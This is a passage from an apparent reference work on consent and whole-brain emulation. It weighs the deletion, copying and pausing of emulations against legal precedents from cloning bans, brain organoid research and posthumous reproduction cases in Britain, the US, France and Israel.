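Donors have some authority over deletion. A competent patient can refuse life-saving treatment, and can often do so in advance. Ending an emulation may also be less serious than a human death. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an operator restores a destroyed emulation from a backup and it loses only its memories since the backup. If the backup is an hour old, this may resemble the memory gap that some sedatives cause. A pause involves no experience. Bostrom and Shulman think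 an emulation could survive a pause the way a person survives a coma, and on that view a short pause is little worse than dreamless sleep.

This reasoning does not cover the thousand copies, because their most recent backup is the original scan. Deleting one would destroy eight years of somebody's life, and it would be little comfort to that copy that 999 others had started from the same scan. The donor's consent cannot outweigh a competent emulation's wish to continue. It can matter when the emulation asks to stop, as evidence that the request is in character, or when the emulation cannot express a wish.

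For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state of each instance when it ends, so that people can revive it later and give it a better existence. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on this might be reasonable. Saving emulations in the same way would make deletion less final, but a thief could run any saved state. A donor who fears misuse more than death might reasonably prefer that no saved state be kept.

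Sandberg also asks whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. He notes that current views on self-experimentation rule this out, but that standards of acceptable risk have changed before. The copy used in the experiment would remember volunteering, and might wish it had been the backup, which would neither feel nor remember the pain.

### Emulations that nobody may run or delete

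Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after. If it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as fearing that laboratories could end up with many such "patients", who would need a lot of resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic prospect of a cure. Some might have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to say what they wanted. Sandberg was also unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to build a better version.

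Doctors may often withdraw a ventilator from someone with no hope of recovery, but they may not kill a brain-damaged patient who breathes unaided. It is unclear which of these switching off an emulation would resemble, because every emulation, even a healthy one, depends on a machine.

Advance instructions could settle some cases. Suppose the donor wrote, "Stop the emulation if it is in distress, cannot tell you what it wants and you do not know how to repair it." If all three conditions hold, her instruction and the emulation's welfare support the same decision, as they did for Mrs Cornel. The operators should follow the instruction even if they think the emulation is a new person, because a guardian who cared about that person would probably decide the same.

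Other instructions should carry less weight. A donor might ask for her emulation to be deleted if it loses most of its memories, but the emulation might be perfectly content without them, much like Margo. Its contentment is a better guide to what it needs than the donor's horror at the prospect. An instruction to keep the emulation running whatever happens should not oblige anyone to prolong agony. No instruction helps if the operators cannot tell whether the emulation is in distress.

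Operators can pause an emulation, which hospitals cannot do with a patient. Pausing would stop the suffering immediately and leave time to look for a repair, but testing a repair means waking the emulation, possibly into the same distress. There is no obviously right number of attempts to make before giving up, so it would be good to ask the donor before the scan how many to allow. The cryonics patient probably left no answer, so somebody else would have to choose for him.

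### Whose wish rules

Until someone runs the scan, only the donor's wishes can be consulted, and if she is alive she should be able to have the scan destroyed. Once an emulation is awake and competent, the donor and the emulation should each decide only about their own continuation. The donor should not be able to delete an emulation that wants to live, even if she regrets the project, or keep one running against its will.

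The stored scan is harder, because the donor and every emulation made from it have an interest in it. The donor may want to destroy it, the first emulation may want to keep it as a backup, and a later copy may want it run again for company. A vote would not work, because whoever holds the scans could win by starting more copies from the one made when the donor was most enthusiastic. Sandberg raised a similar worry, that people might stuff ballot boxes with copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. That seems sensible for a shared patent, but a majority of copies has no more right than the donor to accept a risk on someone else's behalf.

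It would be safer to give the donor and every running emulation a veto over new copies, without letting any of them order another's deletion. A single emulation might then block copies that all the others want, so the rule should let each emulation keep a backup of itself to replace it if it fails. Enforcing such a rule would be a further problem.

Contracts need similar limits. Sandberg asks whether a contract applies to both copies when one of the parties is copied. If the donor promised a year's work to pay for her scan, and the promise bound every copy, 1,000 copies would owe a total of 1,000 years. If the promise was for one calendar year and the copies ran at 100 times normal speed, each would do a century of work.

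Can a donor give up the right to withdraw in advance, for herself and every later copy? The nearest human case is selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill discussed in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that we should generally let people dispose of their own lives as they choose, because a voluntary choice is evidence that the result is at least endurable to them. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all further use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him. Mill therefore concluded that the law should not enforce the sale. He also doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to withdraw.

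The philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed. He thought a free system would let someone sell himself. People do make other choices they cannot undo, such as having a destructive scan, but a scan does not put anyone's will at another person's disposal, as an irrevocable licence to run and edit emulations does. Nozick's seller also has to live as a slave himself, whereas a donor who signs such a licence may be dead or living comfortably while her copies do the work.

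In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), written as an encyclopaedia article, a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo lets researchers scan his brain in 2031. At first, laboratories need permission from him or an organisation he founded to make each copy. Then they begin to share the scan without asking, and American courts rule that he has no right to control its use. His copies, many of them workers, eventually live more than 150 billion subjective years in total.

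This is fiction, so it is not evidence that anything similar would happen. Acevedo did not sign an open-ended agreement either, but the courts' decision has the same effect. He comes to see the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. Yet each new copy wakes up cheerful and ready to help, because the scan dates from before anyone knew what uploading would lead to. A veto would let Acevedo stop people from starting more copies, but not delete a running copy that wanted to continue. Someone would have to tell that copy what Acevedo had learned since 2031 and let it decide for itself whether to continue.

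## Legal precedents on making a being from a consenting donor: cloning and brain organoids

No court appears to have ruled on what the donor of a brain scan can authorise. But lawmakers and research ethicists have spent almost thirty years on two biological cases in which a willing person supplies cells and something new grows from them. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the donor's genes, while brain organoid research produces a small piece of brain tissue that might one day become complex enough to feel something.

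### Whether consent is a defence to cloning

In January 1998, less than a year after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, European governments agreed on a treaty against cloning people. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead". It has no exception for a donor who consents, although the convention it supplements makes free and informed consent the normal condition for medical interventions. The protocol also bars states from using the convention's general exceptions, which let them restrict its protections for reasons such as public health. The ban came into force in March 2001 for the states that had ratified it.

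On 15 November 2001 the High Court held that Britain's existing law on embryos did not cover those made by nuclear replacement, the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. According to the Department of Health's notes on the resulting statute, this meant the fertility regulator could no longer prevent cloning by refusing a licence. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* became law nineteen days after the ruling. It made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The section on the offence does not mention donor consent, only a prosecutor's consent to bringing the case. In 2009 a broader rule replaced the Act. It defines a "permitted" embryo as one that comes from an egg and sperm and has unaltered DNA, so a donor's consent cannot make a cloned embryo permitted.

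The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has bound member states since 2009 when they apply EU law. In medicine and biology, Article 3 requires respect for the free and informed consent of the person concerned, and it lists the prohibition of reproductive cloning as a separate requirement. If a donor's consent could lift the prohibition, there would have been little reason to list it separately.

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. It mentions dangers to "the individuals involved" and has no consent exception. The declaration is not binding and passed by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. However, the speeches in the United Nations press release show that the dispute was mostly about therapeutic cloning, in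 which researchers make cloned embryos for their cells and never implant them. Many delegates who voted against the text condemned reproductive cloning, and Singapore's representative said everyone still agreed on banning it. Only Poland's representative mentioned donors' willingness, as a condition for using stem cells.

So none of the four makes the donor's consent a defence. Legislators almost certainly considered willing donors, since the most likely customers for cloning were people who wanted a child with their own genes. They presumably thought the donor's wishes did not resolve their objections.

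These laws would not stop anyone from running an emulation, because an emulation has no genome. The European protocol defines genetic identity as having the same nuclear genes, and New South Wales' *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* defines an embryo partly as "a biological entity with a human nuclear genome". The British episode is also a warning to anyone drafting a ban on sentient systems. For a few weeks, until higher courts reversed the High Court's ruling, a new technique seemed to fall outside a law written with an older one in mind.

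### Why governments banned it

In 1997 President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on cloning. Its report, *Cloning Human Beings*, concluded that nobody should try to create a child by cloning at that time, mainly because it was not safe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The commission recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to review the evidence again.

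In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up, unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. The council argued that even experiments to make cloning safer would be unethical, because the first cloned child could not have agreed to take part, so there was no ethical way to find out whether cloning could ever become safe. It also worried that parents would come to think of children as products and that family relationships would become confused.

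The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) gives different reasons. One is that people need protection against a third party deciding their genetic make-up in advance. A donor who has herself cloned is a third party in this sense, even though the genes are hers. The other main reason is that cloning treats people as instruments. The report adds that a hypothetical case that seemed to avoid this would not be enough to justify cloning.

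| Reason for banning cloning | Who gave it | Does it apply to emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure is unsafe for the child | 1997 commission | Yes, since a faulty emulation might suffer as soon as it wakes |
| The child cannot agree to the experiment | 2002 council | Yes, if the emulation is a new person |
| A third party decides someone's genes | Council of Europe | Not literally, but a donor passes on far more than genes |
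| People may treat clones as instruments | Council of Europe | Yes, especially if a company can sell the emulation's work |
| Family relationships become confused | 2002 council | Yes, since the emulation may remember the donor's husband as its own |
| Women may be exploited | UN General Assembly | Not in the same way, since nobody has to supply eggs or carry a pregnancy |

The safety argument is in one way stronger against emulation than against cloning. Most failed cloning attempts end before there is anyone to suffer, whereas a failed emulation might be an adult mind in distress from the start. However, its operators could pause it.

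The 2002 council's argument about the first cloned child depends on the child being a different person from the donor. Surgeons may try a new operation on a first patient because that patient agreed to it. Nobody thinks that a cloned baby is the donor, so lawmakers never had to consider a donor who said that she would be the one to live with the result. The dying patient who wants to be emulated makes that claim. The bans are therefore strong evidence of how legislators treat consent when the new being is plainly someone else, but little evidence of how they would treat her claim.

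#### Procreative liberty

The legal scholar John Robertson defended procreative liberty, a strong presumption that people may decide whether and how to have children. He thought that an infertile couple who wanted to raise a cloned child could have much the same claim to cloning as other couples have to fertility treatment. In his view, a state could stop them only with evidence of serious harm, and he doubted that cloning harms a child who could not otherwise have existed.

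The philosopher Dan Brock, who wrote a paper for the 1997 commission, agreed that cloning was then too risky for the clone, but he found most other objections weak. One was that a clone, as the "later twin" of someone whose life people could already see, would feel that its own future was settled. Brock replied that this belief would be mistaken because genes do not determine how a life goes. The British philosopher John Harris thought appeals to human dignity were too vague to justify a ban. He pointed out that identical twins share their genes without any loss of dignity, and that ordinary parents also have children partly for their own purposes.

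These replies offer limited help to a consenting donor. Robertson had in mind people who want to raise a child, which is not what the dying patient wants. Brock's reply relies on the large difference between having someone's genes and having her life, and an emulation would remove most of that difference. It would have the donor's habits and regrets, and perhaps her debts. Harris's twins have separate experiences from the beginning, while two emulations from one scan would remember the same forty or fifty years.

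Harris's complaint about dignity still helps the donor. A government that refused her request in the name of human dignity would have to explain whose dignity it was protecting and from what. If its concern was that the emulation might suffer, it would do better to say that than to appeal to dignity.

### Consent to growing a brain organoid

Researchers make a brain organoid by turning a donor's cells, often skin cells, back into stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Under the right conditions, the stem cells organise themselves into something like part of an early fetal brain. The organoid has no blood vessels, so it stays about the size of a pea or smaller. Nearly all scientists think present organoids are not conscious, although at least one theory of consciousness implies that some could be.

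An organoid has the donor's genes, but cloning laws generally do not cover it because it is tissue, not a whole human being. *The legal personhood of human brain organoids* endorses this view for now but questions whether it would hold for a more mature organoid. In many countries, a person counts as dead once the brain has irreversibly lost the ability to integrate the body. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, reason that an organoid able to integrate a body might therefore count as a living human individual, and that making one might amount to reproductive cloning. According to *Animus*, a working copy of a person's brain could be a clone of that person.

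#### Why the donor's consent is not enough

*The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest discussion of what a donor can agree to. It begins with two uncertainties. Nobody knows how to tell whether a complex organoid would be conscious, and even if it were, people would disagree about how much that mattered, especially if its experiences were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

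Both uncertainties complicate ordinary consent. Many tissue banks rely on broad consent, but some donors who support medical research might object to helping create a conscious being. The legal scholar Henry Greely therefore recommends asking donors specifically about such controversial uses, and recontacting those whose cells are already in storage. But specific consent is also difficult, since researchers cannot describe a risk they do not understand. Kataoka and colleagues accept that a competent donor may knowingly agree to something uncertain, but think her consent may become invalid if the uncertainty is great enough.

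Kataoka and colleagues mainly argue that the donor's consent is necessary but not sufficient, even if she understands everything. When a volunteer accepts a risk to her own body, her agreement largely justifies it. But a conscious organoid that researchers harm or destroy is a third party, and the donor is not entitled to decide on risks to third parties. They compare this to research that puts human cells into animals. The human donor has to agree, but her agreement does not show that the animals' suffering is reasonable, so an ethics committee has to examine that separately. Similarly, a donor may be untroubled by the possibility that an organoid suffers, but that does not make its suffering less likely.

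They also argue that donors have duties. People should refuse to give their cells to a laboratory that takes no precautions for organoids that might be conscious, whatever they believe about organoids, because donating would make them complicit in unethical research. Kataoka and colleagues warn against using consent as an "ethics-wash" for controversial work, which is close to what this reference calls consent laundering.

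They make three proposals:

- Researchers should ask for consent to each specific project, and ask again when the project changes, as far as they can.
- They should explain both uncertainties to the donor and assure her that ethical oversight will make the research acceptable whatever level of uncertainty she is willing to tolerate.
- They should keep that promise by working out which experiments are most likely to produce suffering and taking precautions against it. One starting point is the set of rules for animal experiments that tells scientists to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and cause less pain.

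The third proposal is the hardest to carry out. Nobody knows how to relieve an organoid's pain, and using fewer organoids might mean using more mice. Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that excessive caution could also delay treatments for human patients.

Kataoka, Lee and Sawai go further, suggesting that protecting the organoid's welfare may be a precondition for valid consent. This seems to confuse whether the donor's consent is valid with whether the experiment is wrong. A donor who understands a cruel experiment and agrees to it has validly waived her own claims over her cells. The experiment is wrong because of what it does to the organoid, and calling her consent invalid suggests that she was the one wronged. For emulation, it is clearer to say that a donor's consent can be valid and still not justify running the scan.

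#### What donors think

In 2020 Haselager and colleagues published interviews with 28 patients and members of the public in the Netherlands. Many were willing to donate cells for brain organoids if they received enough information. They became much more worried when asked to imagine conscious organoids. Many opposed organoids with advanced mental abilities, and some opposed any form of consciousness. They feared misuse, a loss of respect for human uniqueness, and harm to the organoids themselves. Those who thought organoids mattered more morally also wanted stricter limits on research with their own cells.

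This suggests that at least some donors do not consider their own permission sufficient. But 28 people is a small sample, and later findings are more mixed. Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, including the Dutch one, in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (2026) and found broad but qualified support for the research, with more concern about practical matters than about consciousness. In a survey of 326 people in Japan, commercialisation, reproductive cloning and unanticipated risks all worried respondents more than conscious organoids did. In an American survey of 2,095 people, support did not depend on how conscious the organoids were supposed to be. People may also have trouble imagining conscious organoids, since about a quarter of the participants in one experiment on them failed the comprehension checks.

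The studies also differ on broad consent. In Japan, 36% rejected it for making brain organoids and another 37% said it depended on the circumstances. In American interviews with 67 adult donors and parents of child donors, participants often accepted it for health research, though many of the parents wanted researchers to ask their children again once they grew up. Lavazza and Chinaia (2023), in *Human cerebral organoids*, interviewed 21 scientists and found that informed consent was among their most pressing concerns, while the emergence of consciousness did not yet trouble them.

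Inarimori and colleagues discuss two alternatives to broad consent. In "consent for governance", the donor agrees to a set of rules and to the body that enforces them, without approving each experiment. In "dynamic consent", researchers keep in touch with the donor, tell her about new uses and let her change her mind. Dynamic consent would suit the healthy researcher who survives a gentle scan. It can't help the dying patient after her death, but she could choose a governing body and read its rules beforehand. The cryonics patient did neither, and nobody can go back to ask him, as Greely advises.

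#### Guidelines and recent recommendations

The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines are the main international standard for this work, but they are not law. In the 2021 edition, the society found no evidence that brain organoids could be conscious or feel pain, so it did not require specialised review for them. It told researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids became more complex. A 2025 update dealt mainly with laboratory models of embryos. There is still no international legal framework for brain organoids, and Kataoka, Lee and Sawai worry that researchers will move to countries with lax rules.

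A team reported in 2025 that it had joined organoids together to model the pathway that carries pain signals, which does not mean that the tissue felt any pain. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, cite this work as a reason to think about sentience in advance. They present the consensus of a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists who met in Singapore, and oppose a complete ban even if organoids do turn out to be sentient. They argue that laboratories already experiment on mice, which certainly are sentient, so it would be inconsistent to forbid similar research on organoids for that reason alone. They would require a stronger justification the closer an organoid came to sentience. Researchers would have to show that their aim was important and that a less troubling method would not work.

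If regulators treated artificial sentience this way, there would be no general ban, so a donor would not need an exception. An insect or mouse emulation might fit the scheme well. A human emulation would not, because Ishida and colleagues assume that organoids will not have the moral status of human beings in the foreseeable future. We do not allow harmful experiments on unwilling people, even when the benefits are large and no other method is available. Their comparison with mice also persuades only those who accept animal research. They mention banning experiments on all sentient beings, but set the idea aside for practical reasons.

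### Whether shared memories make a difference

A defender of the consent exception can object that an organoid is nothing like an emulation. In *Evaluating neuroprivacy concerns in human brain organoid research*, Kataoka, Ishida and colleagues explain that researchers grow organoids from scratch, so an organoid cannot contain the circuits that hold its donor's memories, intentions and preferences. They call it a misconception that organoids are mental duplicates of their donors, and warn that this idea could lead to needlessly strict rules. But an emulation is supposed to be a mental duplicate, so it might share the donor's values, remember her reasons for agreeing, and think of itself as her.

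This difference is real, but it does not remove the third-party problem. Suppose a future laboratory could give a conscious organoid all the memories of a donor who was still alive elsewhere. If a technician then hurt the organoid, the donor would not feel it, just as John B would not feel the pin in John A's arm in Hayworth's story. The organoid would still be a third party despite sharing her memories, because someone other than the donor would bear the harm. The healthy researcher who survives her scan is in the same position as this donor, so the argument of Kataoka and colleagues applies fully to her emulation.

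The dying patient's case is harder because she will not go on living apart from the emulation, as a cell donor does from an organoid. Her memories might make the emulation her, in which case there is no third party and the argument does not apply. If the emulation is somebody new, the argument applies as it does to the organoid. Work on organoid ethics does not settle which is true, because no one has supposed that a cell donor survives as an organoid.

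The values a donor shares with her emulation do help with the precautions. Kataoka and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what an organoid's basic needs would be. An emulation's donor, however, can tell the operators that she panics in enclosed spaces or could not bear to be cut off from her children, and they can plan for this. A committee should want that information whether or not it believes that the donor will survive as the emulation.

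But the memories also make more kinds of harm possible. An organoid could perhaps feel pain, while an emulation could also be lonely, humiliated or afraid of being switched off. Kataoka and colleagues say that an organoid with humanlike mental abilities should have at least the same protection as human research participants, who can refuse to take part.

An emulation's memories also rule out anonymization, one of the usual safeguards for donated tissue. According to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, the conventional rule for reusing tissue is "consent or anonymization", meaning that researchers either get the donor's permission or remove the information that identifies her. Researchers could not anonymize an emulation by removing a label, as they can with a tube of cells, because it would know its donor's name. It would also know whatever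 her friends and patients had told her in confidence, which she had no right to disclose.

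## Legal precedents on consent after death: posthumous reproduction and body donation

Researchers can usually ask an organoid donor for consent again, but the dying patient and the cryonics patient may be long dead before anyone runs their scans. The law already deals with people in this position when a dead person's sperm, eggs or embryos are used to have a child, and when bodies are donated to science. Posthumous reproduction resembles emulation because it creates a new being who can suffer, and body donation does because the recipient often passes the body on to people the donor never met.

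### Written consent in Britain

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a British clinic may freeze a man's sperm only if he has consented in writing. He must set a maximum storage period and state what should happen to the sperm if he dies or can no longer change his mind. The clinic must first give him relevant information and a chance to have counselling. He can alter or withdraw his consent until the clinic uses the sperm or, if it has made an embryo, until it places the embryo in the womb. The same rules apply to women storing eggs. Since 2022, people have been able to store sperm and eggs for up to 55 years if they renew their consent every ten years. A similar renewal rule would suit a living donor of a brain scan, whose views might change a good deal in that time.

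Diane Blood and her husband Stephen had just started trying for a child when he caught meningitis in February 1995. At her request, doctors took two samples of his sperm while he was in a coma, the second shortly before he was certified dead. He had not consented in writing, and Britain's fertility regulator refused to let her use the sperm there or take it to Belgium.

In *Regina v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, ex parte DB* (1997), the Court of Appeal agreed with the regulator that Mrs Blood could not lawfully be treated in Britain with her dead husband's sperm, because he had not consented in writing. The Act made an exception for a man and woman receiving treatment together, but the judges thought it could not apply after the man had died. Even freezing the sperm had technically been an offence, though they blamed nobody for it. However, they overturned the refusal to let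 her take the sperm abroad, because the regulator had overlooked her right under European law to seek treatment in another member state. The regulator had also feared setting a precedent, but the judges thought the situation could not recur, since no clinic could lawfully store sperm without written consent again. The regulator reconsidered and let the sperm go to Belgium, and Mrs Blood later had two sons.

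The judges called the evidence that Stephen Blood would have signed a form "compelling", but they did not treat it as consent. The Belgian clinic did not insist on a form, so in practice the strict British rule only changed where Mrs Blood had her treatment. A consent rule for emulation would be even easier to avoid, because a company could send a scan abroad as a file.

McCarthy (1997), the regulator's chief executive, told clinics in *Chief Executive's letter* that storing or using a dead person's sperm or eggs without written consent was unlawful. Judges have nevertheless made exceptions for missing or defective paperwork. UK Human Rights Blog's *High Court rules dead partner's sperm can be kept* (2014) describes the case of Elizabeth Warren, whose husband had stored sperm in 2005 so that she could have his child after his death. The court let the clinic keep the sperm without the correct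 written consent, relying on her right to respect for private and family life.

Two years later, a couple wanted to take their dead daughter's eggs to the United States, where the mother would carry a child conceived with donor sperm. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mr and Mrs M v HFEA* (2016), the judges noted that the regulator may waive the requirement for written consent when approving an export, but may not use this power to circumvent the Act. They still allowed the parents' appeal. According to the New Law Journal, the regulator had misstated the evidence of what the daughter wanted and had not explained why she needed more information before she could consent.

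In 2022, the High Court let a widower use the couple's last embryo with a surrogate, although his wife had not consented to this in writing (Zakreski, 2022, *UK court allows posthumous use of embryo despite lack of written consent*). He argued that the couple had never had a proper opportunity to give written consent, and that the court could infer that she would have given it.

These decisions seem humane, since bad forms should not override people's real wishes. But they also show that courts do not strictly enforce a written consent rule when a sympathetic survivor asks for an exception.

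### Changing one's mind

British law also lets someone withdraw after making a promise that another person has relied on. In October 2001, doctors told Natallie Evans that both her ovaries had pre-cancerous tumours and would need to be removed. There was time to collect some eggs first. At the same appointment, a nurse explained that either Evans or her partner, J., could withdraw consent before the clinic implanted an embryo. Evans asked about freezing unfertilised eggs, which the clinic did not do. J. told her that she didn't need to consider it because they were not going to split up. The clinic made six embryos with his sperm. The couple separated the following May, and J. asked the clinic to destroy the embryos.

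Evans had no other chance of a genetically related child, but she lost in every court. In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for private life protects both the decision to become a parent and the decision not to. These decisions conflicted, so one had to be overridden completely. European countries disagreed about when consent becomes irrevocable, so the court gave Britain wide discretion to choose its own rule.

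Evans argued that the law should allow for exceptional cases like hers. The judges thought a rule without exceptions had advantages. Everyone who provided sperm or eggs would know that nobody could use them without continuing consent, and courts would not have to compare Evans's loss with J.'s unwillingness to be a father. The trial judge had found that J. was sincere when he reassured her, but that his reassurances could not bind him permanently. Dignity & Democracy (2026) similarly treats the right to withdraw consent as protecting each partner's dignity.

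For a brain scan, the equivalent of implantation would be the first time someone runs it. Until then, the researcher who survived her scan could withdraw, even if she had promised not to and her employer had spent millions on the project. With a fixed rule, a court would not have to weigh her fears against the employer's losses. But *Evans* would not give her control over an emulation once it was running, since J.'s right to withdraw ended when another person became directly involved.

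The ruling offers much less protection to a donor who has died. The judges accepted the British scheme partly because it required consent to continue, and a dead person cannot withdraw consent. Her last recorded wish stays in force even if people can now do things with a scan that she never imagined. A donor could reduce this problem by appointing someone to withdraw consent for her or by setting an expiry date.

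### What counts as evidence

William Kane left very strong evidence of his wishes. Before killing himself in October 1991, he deposited 15 vials of sperm at a Los Angeles sperm bank and left them in his will to his girlfriend, Deborah Hecht. He also wrote to his two adult children that he hoped she would have his child after his death. The children asked the probate court to have the sperm destroyed, arguing that it was wrong to create a child who would never know its father and that a half-sibling would cause them distress. They also alleged that Hecht had known about his suicide plan and had unduly influenced him.

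In *Hecht v. Superior Court (Kane)* (1993), the California Court of Appeal reversed a judge's order to destroy Kane's sperm. It held that sperm was not ordinary property, but that it was part of Kane's estate because he had had the authority to decide about its use in reproduction. It also found no California public policy against Hecht using the sperm, even though she was unmarried and Kane was dead. The court did not decide whether the will was valid or whether Hecht had influenced him. She eventually received three vials, and two attempts at pregnancy failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lover Wins Custody of Dead Man's Sperm*, an appeal court later rejected the children's claims to the other twelve.

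Part of the reasoning in *Hecht* would be hard to apply to emulation. The court, drawing on an earlier case about embryos, said that nobody else bears the consequences of these decisions as the sperm and egg providers do. This was a fair answer to Kane's adult children, but it left out the child who might be born, just as it would leave out the emulation. A donor's will might settle who owns the disk that holds her scan, but that would not settle whether the heir may run it.

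In Massachusetts, Warren Woodward stored sperm in 1993 because treatment for leukaemia might leave him sterile. He died that October, and two years later his wife Lauren gave birth to twins conceived with the sperm. The Social Security Administration refused the family survivors' benefits, and a federal court asked the state's highest court whether such children could inherit from their father under state law.

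In *Lauren Woodward vs. Commissioner of Social Security* (2002), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that children conceived after their father's death could sometimes inherit from him. The survivor had to prove that the children were genetically his and that he had clearly agreed both to conceiving a child after his death and to supporting it. Silence was not enough, and neither was stored sperm, since a man might store it because he hoped to recover and have children while alive. The court was deciding about inheritance and did not say that Lauren Woodward should have been prevented from conceiving. The Social Security Administration has since applied the same requirements to other claims.

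This distinction between storage and use matters for cryonics patients, because a storage contract would not by itself prove that the patient agreed to emulation. The second requirement in *Woodward* is also worth borrowing. The law could require a dying patient who asks for emulation to agree both to the emulation's creation and to paying for its upkeep, and a donor who thought seriously about the cost might ask for fewer copies.

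In the same case, Lauren Woodward had tried to establish the twins' paternity by submitting acknowledgments of parentage that she signed both as their mother and as administrator of her dead husband's estate. The court held that state law did not allow this. A similar problem could arise if a company held a donor's scan and also managed her estate, because it would be asking itself for permission to run the scan.

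### Inferring consent from relatives

A French court had taken a looser approach in 1984. Alain Parpalaix, who had testicular cancer, left one deposit of sperm and no instructions for its use. He married his girlfriend Corinne two days before he died. The court declined to apply ordinary contract law and held that only his intention mattered. It accepted testimony from his widow and parents that he had deeply wanted her to have his child, but she did not become pregnant. France has since banned posthumous insemination altogether.

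The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in 2018 that posthumous reproduction is justifiable if the dead person authorised it in writing. Without such a document, a clinic may consider a request from the surviving partner, who first needs counselling and time to grieve. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology's task force took a stricter view in 2006 and called for written consent in every case, counselling for the partner, and a wait of at least a year after the death. Israel relies much more on what relatives remember of the dead person's wishes.

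| Rules | If the dead person left nothing in writing | If the parents ask |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unlawful, though courts have made exceptions | Possible only with their child's consent |
| American society's guidance | A clinic may consider a partner's request | No, unless their child authorised it in writing |
| European society's guidance | Not acceptable | The guidance supports use only by a surviving partner |
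| Israel | A court may infer consent | They can have sperm retrieved, but need a court's approval to use it |
| France, Germany and Sweden | Banned, even with written consent | Banned |

Israel's attorney general issued guidelines in 2003 that let a woman use her dead partner's sperm based on his "presumed wish" that she have his child. Ynetnews' *Nearly half of Israeli men oppose posthumous sperm use by parents* reports that since 11 October 2023, four days after the Hamas attack, the government has let parents too request sperm retrieval without going to court. Officers who tell a family of a soldier's death now mention retrieval as an option, because doctors have at most about 72 hours to perform it.

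By November 2025, doctors had retrieved sperm from at least 250 soldiers and members of the security forces, 193 of them at a parent's request. In *'Survival of the nation'*, a highly critical article in +972 Magazine, the sociologist Yael Hashiloni-Dolev described the policy as "Retrieve first, ask legal questions later". Eran Altman, who runs one of the sperm banks, told Delaware Public Media (2026) that doctors had started before they had time to think about what was right.

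Families still need a court's permission to use the sperm. Parents must also find a woman who wants to raise the child as her own, and the court checks that she is not acting under financial or psychological pressure. In June 2025, Hadas Levy became the first woman to have a child with sperm retrieved from a soldier killed in the war. A month later, a court in Eilat made Sharon Eisenkot the first parent of such a soldier to receive permission.

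In April 2026, a judge in Beersheba allowed the family of Yotam Haim, a hostage whom Israeli troops had killed by mistake, to use his sperm with a surrogate. According to QOSHE's *Judge rules slain hostage's family may use his sperm with a surrogate* (2026), Haim's therapist said he had wanted to be a father, and a friend produced messages in which he wrote about having children. His family also recalled that, about two years before his death, he had asked his father to make sure that his parents had grandchildren if anything happened to him. The judge concluded that Haim's wish for continuity was not limited to having a child with a particular woman.

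This is much better evidence than a general assumption that men want descendants. But the account of the most important conversation came from relatives who wanted a grandchild. They may have remembered it perfectly, though Haim could not correct any mistakes. A court would have the same difficulty if a mother testified that her dead son had often talked about living forever.

Surveys suggest that the general assumption is often wrong, and that many young men who want to be fathers do not want to become fathers after they die. Bella Savitsky, a public health researcher, surveyed 600 Jewish Israeli men and found that 47% would not want their parents to use their sperm after their death. Among men in committed relationships, 37% would not want their partner to use it. She recruited the men through social media, radio and newspapers, so the percentages are rough. Other research described by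 +972 Magazine found more opposition among soldiers, with 63% opposed to use by their parents and half opposed to use by a partner.

Savitsky's son was killed on 7 October, and she obtained permission to retrieve his sperm too late. She wants the army to ask soldiers beforehand and follow their answers. In her survey, 71% of the men said they would prefer to record their wishes. *Nearly half of young Israeli men would preserve sperm, study finds* (Yasur Beit-Or, 2026) reports a newer study in which 41.5% of young men were willing to store sperm at a young age. The army has resisted forms on the subject, apparently because officers fear that asking 18-year-olds to think about death would damage morale. Hashiloni-Dolev doubts that forms would help much, because she thinks those who say yes just don't want their parents to be sad.

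Brain preservation is just as urgent as sperm retrieval, so hospitals might also adopt a policy of preserving first and asking later. That would be defensible in itself, because a preserved brain does not suffer in storage. But the Israeli experience suggests that storing tissue creates pressure to use it. Parents who already have their son's sperm have campaigned for a law that would make it easier to use, and the legal scholar Daphna Hacker says that public sympathy for the bereaved puts judges under enormous pressure. Parents would probably press even harder if they believed that a scan could bring back their son, rather than give them a grandchild.

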